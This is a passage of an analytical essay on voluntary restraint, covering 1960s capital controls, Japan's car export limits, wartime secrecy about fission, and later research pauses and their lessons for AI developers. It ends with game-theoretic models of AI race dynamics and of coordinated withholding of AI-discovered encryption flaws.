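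Companies had more choice, because the Commerce Department asked the heads of some 500 corporations to improve their own balance of payments by whatever means suited them. A circular from the New York Fed lists several, including exporting more, bringing foreign income home and borrowing abroad to pay for foreign investments. A company could therefore build a factory in Germany and still comply.

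The banks complied more fully than the companies. Their lending abroad had grown by about $2.5 billion in 1964 and hardly grew at all in 1965. The money companies sent abroad for direct investment in factories and subsidiaries they controlled rose from about $2.4 billion to about $3.4 billion. In December the commerce secretary set stricter targets and called for a "special effort" on direct investment.

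The ceiling does not explain the whole difference. On the day of his request, Johnson also extended a tax to many of banks' longer-term loans to foreigners. Banks could lend the money to eager borrowers at home instead, and the Federal Reserve supervised many of them and lent to them when they ran short. A manufacturer that gave up a foreign factory might lose a market to a competitor for years, and the Commerce Department had much less power over it.

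On 1 January 1968 Johnson made the limits on companies compulsory by executive order. *Restricting Private Direct Investment Abroad to Narrow the Balance-of-Payments Deficit* (Piquet, 1968) analysed the order a week later. Its legal basis was the national emergency that Truman had declared over Korea in 1950, which no president had ended. The banks' programme stayed voluntary, but the Federal Reserve now had authority to make it compulsory.

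The Federal Reserve raised the banks' ceilings in December 1973 (*Voluntary Foreign Credit Restraint Guidelines amended*, 1973) and ended the programme the following month, after almost nine years. During those years American banks opened many branches abroad, which could lend foreign depositors' dollars without breaching the ceiling on lending from home. Companies likewise borrowed in Europe. The payments deficit kept growing in the long run, and the benefits of the 1968 curbs were short-lived, according to EBSCO's account of them.

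### Japan's car exports, 1981–94

Japan's limit on car exports to the United States arose from a trade dispute, not a security concern. But economists have studied it much more closely than the wartime cases, and it shows how companies can profit from selling less.

The three big American car makers lost $4.2 billion in 1980 while Japanese imports boomed. But the agency that rules on damage from imports found that the recession and a shortage of small American cars had hurt the companies more than imports had. According to a history of the decision from George Washington University, this finding left President Reagan without a clear legal basis for a formal agreement with Japan. Asking for one was also awkward because he believed in free trade.

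Two senators had introduced a bill to cap Japanese car imports at 1.6 million a year. Reagan hinted that Japan should set a limit itself, telling its foreign minister that he opposed quotas but could "probably" head them off if it did. The bill had almost no chance of surviving a veto, though Reagan never said he would veto it.

President Reagan's trade representative, William Brock, then flew to Tokyo but refused to name a figure. When the Japanese trade minister suggested 1.7 million cars for one year, Brock telephoned senators in Washington and told them he worried this would not be enough. The next day the minister offered a tighter package, and Brock said the bill was dead. Japan announced a limit of 1.68 million cars for the first year and said restraint would continue in the second.

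Japan agreed to the limit voluntarily, but its car makers, which had at first opposed it, did not really have a choice. According to Toyota's *U.S. Sales Structure Strengthened amid Voluntary Restraints*, the trade ministry gave each company a quota based on its exports in 1979 and 1980 and checked each company's figures every month. The limit stayed at 1.68 million cars for three years, then rose to 1.85 million in 1984 and 2.3 million in 1985. According to Atsumi, the manufacturers complied throughout.

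Exporters could gain from a limit on their sales. Suppose they sell 100 cars for $6,000 each and each car costs them $5,500, so they make $50,000. If a limit of 90 cars pushes the price up to $6,300, they make $800 per car, or $72,000 in all. An exporter that cut its sales alone would lose its buyers to the others long before the price rose that much. A tariff would also raise the price, but the US Treasury would collect the money.

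American companies could also benefit, since they can raise prices without losing more customers to a Japanese rival that has used up its quota. The economist Kala Krishna argues in *Trade Restrictions as Facilitating Practices* that the limits may have benefited car makers in both countries at the expense of the American public.

Levinsohn, Berry and Pakes (1999), in *Voluntary Export Restraints on Automobiles*, estimated how much the limit actually raised prices. They modelled how buyers choose between cars, using 2,217 observations of individual car models from 1971 to 1990, and assumed that each company sets its prices to earn as much as possible. For the price of any model j, this means that

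sⱼ + Σₖ (pₖ − cₖ − λVₖ) ∂sₖ/∂pⱼ = 0

Here s is a model's market share, p is its price and c is the cost of making one more. The sum covers all the models the company sells. V equals 1 for cars that count against the export limit and 0 for other cars. The unknown is λ, the tax per car that would have led to the same prices as the limit. If λ is zero, the limit did not affect prices.

The table gives the study's estimates of this implied tax, with standard errors in brackets, next to the limit and the number of cars imported. The figures come from Rysman's lecture slides, *Structural Econometrics in Industrial Organization* (2009), which reproduce parts of the study. The limits are higher than the ones above because they include utility vehicles and cars for Puerto Rico.

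| Year from April | Limit (millions) | Imports (millions) | Implied tax per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 1.83 | 1.83 | −$85 ($187) |
| 1982 | 1.83 | 1.83 | −$22 ($228) |
| 1983 | 1.83 | 1.85 | $1 ($248) |
| 1984 | 2.02 | 2.03 | $403 ($245) |
| 1985 | 2.51 | 2.61 | $361 ($303) |
| 1986 | 2.51 | 2.52 | $675 ($307) |
| 1987 | 2.51 | 2.38 | $1,558 ($353) |
| 1988 | 2.51 | 2.12 | $1,490 ($379) |
| 1989 | 2.51 | 2.02 | $1,277 ($458) |
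| 1990 | 2.51 | 1.91 | $1,063 ($469) |

For the first three years the limit apparently had no effect on prices. The United States was in recession in 1981 and the main bank lending rate was close to 19%, so Japanese companies might not have sold more cars without the limit. They still had a reason to ship their full quotas, because a company that fell short risked a smaller quota later. The effect on prices is statistically clear only from 1986.

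The estimated implied tax was highest from 1987 on, even though imports had already dropped below the limit and a limit that nobody reaches should not raise prices. Perhaps some companies were still constrained by their own quotas while others were below theirs. The yen also nearly doubled against the dollar between 1985 and 1988, which made Japanese cars more expensive to sell in America. In the model, exchange rates had almost no effect on costs, which Levinsohn and colleagues call "somewhat surprising". Some of the price rises attributed to the limit may therefore have come from the stronger yen.

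Robert Crandall, an economist at the Brookings Institution, estimated that the limit had added $1,500 to $2,500 to the price of Japanese cars by mid-1984, several times the implied tax for that year. Robert Feenstra found in *Voluntary Export Restraint* that better quality explained a major part of the price rise at the start, because companies with a fixed number of cars to sell chose to send more expensive ones. Toyota promoted its sporty Celica and also pushed small trucks, which the limit on passenger cars did not cover.

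Most of the evidence suggests that car makers profited. Crandall put the gain to Japanese companies at up to $3 billion in 1984 alone, and according to Rysman's summary, Levinsohn and colleagues found that Japanese profits rose. City Journal's *Lessons from Protectionism Past* reports that the same study put the extra profits of American car makers at $10 billion over the decade and the net loss to the United States at nearly $3 billion. The standard error on that loss is $7.5 billion, however, so the country as a whole may have broken even, although car buyers lost money.

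By 1983 the three big American carmakers were earning a combined $6.3 billion, and in March 1985 Reagan announced that he was no longer asking Japan to limit its car exports. Japan kept a limit for nine more years. The larger Japanese exporters had reason to welcome this, because quotas based on past sales protected them from each other and from smaller rivals.

Profit may not have been the main reason, though. According to Atsumi, Japan was wary of further trade disputes. The Los Angeles Times' *Japanese Car Export Quota to Be Reduced* reported that when the ministry lowered the limit to 1.65 million in 1992, it hoped to forestall protectionist laws in the United States. By then the limit cost the companies little, because they had built factories in America, and in 1993 they made more cars there than they shipped from Japan. The limit ended in March 1994, as new world trade rules were about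 to ban such arrangements.

### Whether holding back costs money or earns it

These cases suggest that companies are more likely to comply with a request to hold back when doing so earns them money than when it costs them money. Car makers in 1941 gave up very little output during a boom, but General Motors readily dropped a redesign that would have cost it money. In 1965 the banks mostly complied because they could lend at home instead, while the companies kept investing abroad until the government forced them to stop. Japan's limit, which probably made money for the largest exporters, stayed in place for nine years after the request ended.

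Four cases can't prove the rule. In Japan a ministry enforced the quotas, and the American banks answered to their supervisor, so profit wasn't the only reason those companies complied. The test is still useful because it shows how strong the other pressures need to be.

Holding back a model costs an AI developer money if it acts alone. The company has already paid to train the model, and a better one will soon replace it, so each week of delay leaves less time to earn that money back. If all the leading developers limited access at once, they might be able to charge more, as the car makers did, although customers could switch to older models or ones that anyone can download.

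Development restraint is less clear-cut, because a company that postpones training also postpones paying for it. Computing has tended to get cheaper, so the same training run may cost less later. If the price of computing falls by 30% a year, a six-week delay, the length that Anthropic announced in November, saves about 4% of the cost of a run, or $40 million on a $1 billion run. A company with $50 billion of annual sales would lose more than that in revenue if the delay reduced its sales during those six weeks by just 1%.

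The saving also depends on how the company gets its computing. A company that rents chips by the hour can wait for a lower price, but one that owns them or has signed a long contract pays for them whether or not it trains a model. It can still use them to serve customers, and if it has more customers than it can serve, it might earn more in the short run by delaying training. Such a delay may be profitable, so it does not prove that the company will hold back when doing so hurts its business.

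Waiting makes more financial sense for developers if they all do it, because none loses customers to a newer model and each postpones an expensive training run. Car makers could have saved money in a similar way by all skipping their 1943 models. The company with the best model gains most, because a joint delay prolongs its lead, just as quotas based on past exports protected Toyota. A company close behind has more reason to refuse. Rivals may therefore suspect the leader's motives when it calls for a joint slowdown, even if it is sincere about the danger.

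Profitable restraint may also fail to reduce the danger. Japanese companies made up for selling fewer cars by selling larger and more powerful ones. An AI developer could likewise serve fewer customers at higher prices while continuing to train stronger models.

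## Withholding dangerous knowledge, from nuclear fission to AI-found flaws in encryption

An appeal to withhold knowledge has to persuade everyone who has it, because once one scientist publishes a secret, readers can't unlearn it and the others' silence no longer protects it. A quota on car sales can survive a violation. If one car maker sells a few thousand cars too many, the other companies' restraint still limits the total.

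Even that may not be enough, because someone who never heard the appeal may make the same discovery and publish it. Suppose five groups either have a result or could find it, and each has a 2% chance of publishing it in any given month. The chance that it is still secret after t months is 0.98⁵ᵗ, or about 30% after a year. With only one such group, the chance after a year is 78%. The five-group figure assumes the groups act independently, which is optimistic because a hint that reaches one of them often reaches the others.

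Scientists also have a strong reason to publish quickly. By custom, credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes first, so a physicist who waits can lose all of it.

Withholding research can also alert experts. If a subject fills the journals one year and disappears the next, they may guess that someone has found something worth hiding.

### Szilard's appeal of 1939

The best-documented attempt to withhold a discovery began with Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis. In 1933 he realised that if an atom released two particles whenever one struck it, the reaction could sustain itself and release enormous energy. Two years later he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. The historian Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists thought the reaction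 unworkable and the secrecy alien to science.

In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that other scientists had split uranium atoms by hitting them with neutrons. A chain reaction would be possible if each split (fission) released enough neutrons to split more atoms. Szilard urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the research secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who ran a competing group in Paris, that physicists might need to stop publishing on the subject and that he would cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own uranium work and did not mention secrecy.

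No cable came, so Joliot's group assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In March it published the news that fission does release neutrons.

Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard then pressed Fermi to withhold them. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to go along with the majority and asked the journal to delay publication. When the French paper appeared, he concluded that there was nothing left to keep secret.

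Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases, and whether a chain reaction was possible depended on that number. He also thought that continued silence would pressure Joliot, since the Americans could read Joliot's results while he could not read theirs.

On 31 March Szilard and his friends cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that the plan would work but drafted instructions to his institute in Copenhagen. A group in Washington that had also detected neutrons agreed to hold back its papers. Weart writes that the main thing missing was the agreement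 of the French.

Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and he feared that a competitor would publish first and that his group would then struggle to raise money for nuclear power. His group knew of only two backers of the pact, both refugees on the fringes of Columbia. It found it hard to believe that every laboratory would comply, and doubted that manuscripts passing between four countries could be kept from Germany and the Soviet Union. A news release had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had already announced the key result. Szilard cabled a correction, but Joliot still decided to publish.

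The Columbia physicists then released their own papers, ending a silence of about three weeks. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two other scientists wrote to the War Office. Official uranium research followed in both countries.

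Weart judges that Szilard came "within an inch of success", which may be generous. German scientists had taken part in the discovery of fission and could have counted the neutrons on their own, so the pact would probably have gained months rather than years. Joliot's doubts were reasonable given what he knew. He might have answered differently if the appeal had come from Fermi, whose only letter to him had confirmed that Joliot had a competitor.

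### The review committee of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission. America was still neutral, and its journals kept publishing fission research. Szilard asked the government's new uranium committee to deal with secrecy, but the only response, in April 1940, was an admiral's suggestion that the physicists censor themselves.

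He had already begun to do so, one paper at a time. In February he had asked the *Physical Review* to hold back his own calculations for a nuclear reactor. That spring he asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but he kept the result secret after a senior colleague at Columbia eventually asked him to.

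German scientists later measured carbon themselves, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Weart suggests that Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But the physicist Wilhelm Hanle told the German army in 1941 that impurities had spoiled the measurement, and the army still preferred heavy water because purifying carbon would be expensive. Withholding the figure may therefore have mattered less than it seems.

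In late May 1940 Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would also split. The element was plutonium, later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Three weeks later the *Physical Review* printed a paper from Berkeley describing the first step of the same process. The two scientists who wrote it had not seen any connection with fission, so they had no reason to hold it back.

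Protests came from as far away as Britain. By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had found a better method than persuading individuals. He became chair of a subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council, a respected scientific body, and wrote to journal editors, who agreed to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee cleared the harmless ones for publication and circulated the sensitive ones to a small number of researchers. Breit expected the withheld papers to appear eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit.

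Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement. The fall of France had removed most of the doubts about the plan. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier. The design also helped, because nearly every important American physics paper went through a single journal. Breit needed a few editors to agree rather than every physicist, and he could catch a paper whose authors did not see the danger. Withheld papers kept their original date, which protected the researchers' claim to have been first.

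Once the government took over bomb research, secrecy became compulsory. In January 1941, the *Physical Review* received a paper on the discovery of plutonium but did not print it until 1946.

### Flerov and the missing papers

In 1940, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. When Germany invaded, the Soviet Union suspended its nuclear research and Flerov trained as an air force engineer. He looked through American journals and found no new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded, correctly, that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging that Soviet research resume. The New York Review of Books tells the story in its review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb.

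The letter probably did not start the Soviet project. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. Soviet spies had meanwhile obtained a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible, along with information about a German project. According to The New York Review of Books, this intelligence made Stalin think seriously about nuclear research.

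Flerov's inference still shows a weakness of the 1940 scheme. The committee hid what American physicists had learned, but the absence of papers revealed that they had learned something. Even that can be valuable, because a researcher who knows an answer exists will search longer. Letting harmless papers through makes the gap less conspicuous, but it also increases the risk that the committee will miss the connection, as the Berkeley researchers did.

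### The wartime press code

The American press faced the same difficulty. In January 1942 the Office of Censorship issued a code asking newspapers and radio stations not to report certain subjects, such as troop movements, without official approval. Its director, Byron Price, was a former news editor at the Associated Press. Compliance was voluntary, and deliberate violations were very rare.

Editors had other reasons to be careful. Later that year prosecutors took the *Chicago Tribune* to a grand jury over a story implying that the navy had known Japan's plans before the battle of Midway. The jurors brought no charges, but editors could see that the government had laws it could use against them. Dropping a story also put a newspaper at little disadvantage, because it could expect its competitors to do the same.

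In June 1943 Price asked editors not to mention atomic energy, which meant telling thousands of people roughly what the secret was about. His list of sensitive elements included uranium, but also hafnium and rhenium, which had no part in the bomb and made it harder to guess which elements mattered.

The following year the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* printed a story, based on published science, about a uranium bomb. Government agents then visited the editor, John Campbell. By his own account, he told them that his readers would notice if stories about atomic power stopped. Price ended the code, which had lasted about three and a half years, when Japan surrendered in August 1945.

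### Genes, codes and influenza

In July 1974 eleven biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genes from different organisms. They feared the experiments might create bacteria that resisted antibiotics, produced toxins or carried genes from tumour viruses. Postponing research is closer to development restraint than to release restraint.

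As far as anyone knows, nobody broke the moratorium. It lasted about seven months, until scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975 agreed that most of the experiments could go ahead with suitable precautions that official rules later incorporated. The letter's signatories had called for such a conference, so biologists knew from the start that they were waiting for a meeting some months away. Several of them were leaders in the field and were postponing their own experiments, which must have made their request easier to accept than Szilard's.

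The NSA had much less success with cryptography, the science of codes. Its director had warned that open research could harm national security, and in 1981 a study group of academics and officials proposed that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication. The agency could ask for changes, which the author could refuse. One member, George Davida, dissented. The agency had tried to impose secrecy on an invention of his in 1978, so he knew it might resort to compulsion if an author refused a request.

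Some authors sent in their papers, others ignored the scheme, and open research kept growing. In 1989 the agency asked Xerox not to publish an encryption paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the company's researchers. Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. But a reviewer passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet, apparently against Merkle's wishes.

The influenza pause began after the findings were partly public. In 2011, laboratories in Rotterdam and Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. One of the scientists described his results at a conference that September. In December, a US advisory board asked the journals to leave out details that would let others repeat the work.

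On 20 January 2012, 39 researchers announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days while governments and scientists discussed the risks. The discussions took longer, and the researchers kept extending the pause until 23 January 2013. Some American laboratories waited even longer for new funding rules. Governments paid for much of this research, so a laboratory that restarted too soon could have lost its grants.

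The advisory board dropped its objections to the two papers in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and both were in print by the end of June. Researchers kept up the pause on new experiments for about seven months after the original findings came out.

### The encryption flaws of 2026

Encryption protects bank transfers, private messages and software updates by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A large enough quantum computer could break two widely used kinds, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. No such computer exists yet, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has issued "post-quantum" standards meant to resist one. The main two, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

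AI systems may find shortcuts in this mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results from an internal model, and some leading cryptographers worried about what such models might find next, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*. Two sets of findings then became public within days of each other, and many people confused them.

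#### Anthropic's published lattice papers

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers that it had produced with unreleased Claude models. One describes a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA faster than any known method, but only at sizes far beyond those in use. In an invented example, a method that needs 10³⁰⁰ × n³ steps is faster than one that needs 2ⁿ steps only once n passes about 1,000, and at that size both are too slow to be practical.

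Independent researchers told NPR that the attack would need at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026)). Anthropic said the work had no practical consequences for today's security but had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the efficient kind that both standards use. The other three papers raised Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices.

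Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption* reports that Anthropic privately showed the findings to several cryptographers on 16 November, so it withheld them from the public for about two weeks after that. It also gave drafts to the US government. The contents stayed fairly secret, but people learned that there was a finding. On Friday 27 November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a major breakthrough was coming but that it would not endanger systems in use. That Sunday, an Anthropic engineer linked to the website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new group of cryptographers. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) describes how speculation then spread.

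The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had received a draft, publicly reassured bitcoin owners before the papers came out. The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026) reported that he later asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to people like him to calm the public. His criticism is fair, because Anthropic could have announced at the start that no system in use was at risk while revealing very little about the mathematics. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, nevertheless told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to attack cryptography, because it becomes trustworthy by surviving such attacks.

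#### The undisclosed findings

On 2 December, two days after Anthropic's papers, the NSA and two other federal cyber offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They did not name the systems and said the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption.

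The same day, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly backed a faster transition. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes a cryptographer who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare". Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that he had been briefed and that it was "a big deal", but that he could not yet give all the details (ABC News, *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026).

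At first it was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's lattice papers. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, pointed out that the NSA had referred to several companies and left its advice on the lattice standards unchanged. A US official then said the warning concerned a different discovery, according to the Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

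In a joint statement published by OpenAI on 5 December, the companies confirmed that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had separately found flaws in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them in recent months while testing unreleased models. The flaws do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not say whether they had found the same flaws. If they had, those flaws were discovered twice before the public heard of them.

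Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still advised businesses to move quickly to the new standards.

The vagueness is easier to defend here than in Anthropic's case. The physicists of 1940 could keep silent because the public did not need to act. But banks, software companies and government offices have to replace weak encryption themselves, and they are unlikely to hurry without a reason. Publishing the flaws would give them a good one, but it would also help attackers, and replacing encryption can take years. The agencies therefore disclosed that flaws existed without saying what they were.

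Attackers can still learn from this that AI models can find such flaws, and that these ones are not in the post-quantum standards. In its guidance, the NSA also told operators to remove several methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies. But the agency had never approved those methods for its most sensitive networks, and it did not say that anyone had weakened them. The list may therefore hide the methods with real flaws among routine removals, much as Price's list hid uranium among other elements.

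Keeping a flaw secret also can't protect everything. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, and switching to better encryption will not protect the messages they have recorded.

Keeping a flaw secret is a form of release restraint, but a company gives up much less by doing so than by restricting the release of a whole model. OpenAI and Anthropic lose some scientific credit and hardly any sales. They also had reason to stay on good terms with the NSA, whose director has a large say in which of their models qualify for government testing. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence that they would hold back a profitable product.

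### Holders, rivals and end dates

The table compares the cases by how many people had to cooperate, who outside the arrangement could undo it, and whether anyone had said when it would end.

| Case | Who had to hold back | Outside rivals | Stated end | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | A handful of laboratories in four countries | German and Soviet scientists | When physicists were certain of no harm | About 3 weeks |
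| Fission, 1940 | US physicists, through a few journal editors | German and Soviet scientists | None | Until compulsory secrecy replaced it |
| Press code, 1942 | Thousands of newspapers and radio stations | Few | None, but tied to the war | About 3½ years |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Biologists worldwide | Few | A conference in early 1975 | About 7 months |
| Cryptography papers, 1981 | Any author in the field | Foreign and commercial researchers | No fixed date | Never took full hold |
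| H5N1 experiments, 2012 | 39 researchers and their laboratories | Few | 60 days | About a year |
| Encryption flaws, 2026 | Two AI companies, the US government and the firms it briefed | Other AI developers and foreign agencies | Apparently none | Some months, and continuing on 5 December |

Restraint could fail even when only a few people held the knowledge. Szilard needed the cooperation of only a few laboratories and failed because of one, Joliot's, while Price's code held among thousands of editors. Joliot stood to lose credit, funding and his lead in nuclear power by withholding his results, whereas most editors had little to gain from printing a troopship's route. The number of people who hold the knowledge may matter less than how much the person with the most to gain would benefit from publishing it.

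The scientists who joined the recombinant DNA moratorium and the influenza pause had few serious rivals outside the agreements, and both pauses had a stated end. The end date probably made it easier to agree, since 60 days is a small sacrifice for a laboratory and each extension was a smaller step than the original pause. But people may also find it easier to set a date when they think the danger is manageable, so the date may not explain much of why the scientists agreed.

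Few organizations know the encryption flaws, but capable rivals could find them too. The agencies expect criminals and foreign adversaries to eventually have similar AI capabilities, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). A foreign intelligence service that found the flaws would probably use them quietly instead of publishing them, so it could know about them without OpenAI, Anthropic or the NSA noticing.

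The flaws might not stay secret until the vulnerable systems have been replaced, which is the obvious time to publish them. An executive order of June 2026 sets deadlines of 2030 for changing how the US government's most important systems exchange keys and 2031 for changing their digital signatures, and agencies have until 2035 to finish the whole transition. If just one outside group had a 2% chance each month of finding and publishing the flaws, the chance of keeping them secret for five years would be about 30%.

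## Why rivals find it hard to hold back

OpenAI and Anthropic gave up little by keeping quiet about flaws in encryption, but holding back a frontier model can put a company in a prisoner's dilemma with its rivals. If two companies faced that choice only once, each would do better by racing, whatever the other did. But developers face it month after month, so a company that breaks a promise today may be worse off later. Whether that prospect leads both companies to keep their promises depends largely on how soon each would find out that the other had broken one.

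### A simple model of mutual restraint

Suppose two developers decide every month whether to race or hold back. The table gives one developer's monthly payoff. The numbers and the time limits that follow from them are illustrative.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Race | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Two developers agree to hold back, and each will race permanently if it discovers that the other has cheated. Discovery takes k months. Each developer values a payoff next month at d times the same payoff today, so d is close to 1 for a patient company and lower for one that needs money soon.

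A developer that keeps its promise earns R every month, which is worth R/(1 − d) in total. One that cheats earns T for k months and P from then on, which is worth

[T(1 − dᵏ) + Pdᵏ] / (1 − d)

Keeping the promise is at least as good if

dᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With these payoffs, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If d is 0.95, then d¹³ is about 0.51 and d¹⁴ is about 0.49, so mutual restraint holds if the detection lag is 13 months or less.

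Restraint is more fragile if both developers expect to resume racing when the emergency ends. Suppose the emergency has a 20% chance of ending each month. The threat of retaliation next month then matters only if the emergency continues, so d falls to 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76. Since 0.76² is about 0.58 and 0.76³ is about 0.44, the longest lag that restraint can survive drops from 13 months to two.

A fixed end date is worse still, at least in theory. Nobody can punish cheating in the final month, so both sides will race then. That means the threat of racing in the final month can't deter cheating the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Yet the biologists of 1974 kept a moratorium that had a stated end, which suggests that few of them were tempted to break it.

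Anything that shortens k, such as placing inspectors in a rival's laboratory, makes restraint easier to sustain. But the model leaves out false alarms, in which a developer mistakes a rival's ordinary work for cheating and starts a race by accident. The model also assumes that retaliation will still hurt the cheater when it comes, which is doubtful if a few months of secret progress could give the cheater a permanent advantage.

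### If neither side wants to race alone

If T falls from 5 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, each developer would rather hold back with its rival than race ahead alone, perhaps because it thinks a model built in a hurry could destroy it too. The right-hand side of the condition becomes negative, so neither developer gains by cheating, however slow detection is.

The danger is now mistrust, because racing is still the best response to a rival that races (a payoff of 1 is better than 0). If a developer thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, it expects 3p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so it should hold back only if p is at least one half. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. Both developers holding back and both racing are stable outcomes.

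*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, because the dangers make mutual restraint the better outcome for each of them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the claim that racing is in a country's interest whatever its opponent does, partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race. If these papers are right, appeals for restraint are more likely to succeed. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that every change that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, which is easier to solve.

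Which game applies depends on how dangerous each developer believes its next model is, and outsiders can't observe that belief. Two companies could be playing different games, one with a T of 2 and the other with a T of 5.

Some developers might prefer a race even if everyone joined it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players earned 2 points each in a round when both played unsafe and only 1 each when both played safe, but unsafe play built up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole game, a player in a safe pair could expect 59 points and a player in an unsafe pair 68 × (1 − p), where p is the accumulated risk. Mutual safety therefore gave a higher expected score only if p was above about 13%.

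Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, derive the type of game from profits and danger instead of assuming it. In their model two companies choose how fast to develop, from a complete halt to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate g. When the better model gets ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits for good. A company's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at the lower rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is roughly the rate of disaster that a company would face in a race:

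- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race, and lasting joint restraint is not stable.
- Between that level and (1 − g)α, both racing and restraint are stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable and an unconditional race is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Between the boundaries, restraint generally lasts only if each company can see the other's internal progress soon enough. Above the upper one, restraint can last however late that progress becomes visible.

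An emergency could move companies up this scale by making a disaster seem more likely. When the alarm fades, they may move back down, even though the technology is no safer. The model doesn't allow for that, because its two companies know the true risk. They also care about a disaster only because it would reduce their profits, so real companies with any concern for the public should find restraint easier than the model suggests.

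### More rivals and more information

An earlier model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), covers races with more than two competitors. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

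A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e = 1, the team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth se. But if the team wins, which each of the n teams does 1/n of the time, the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. Adding teams raises the danger because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness.

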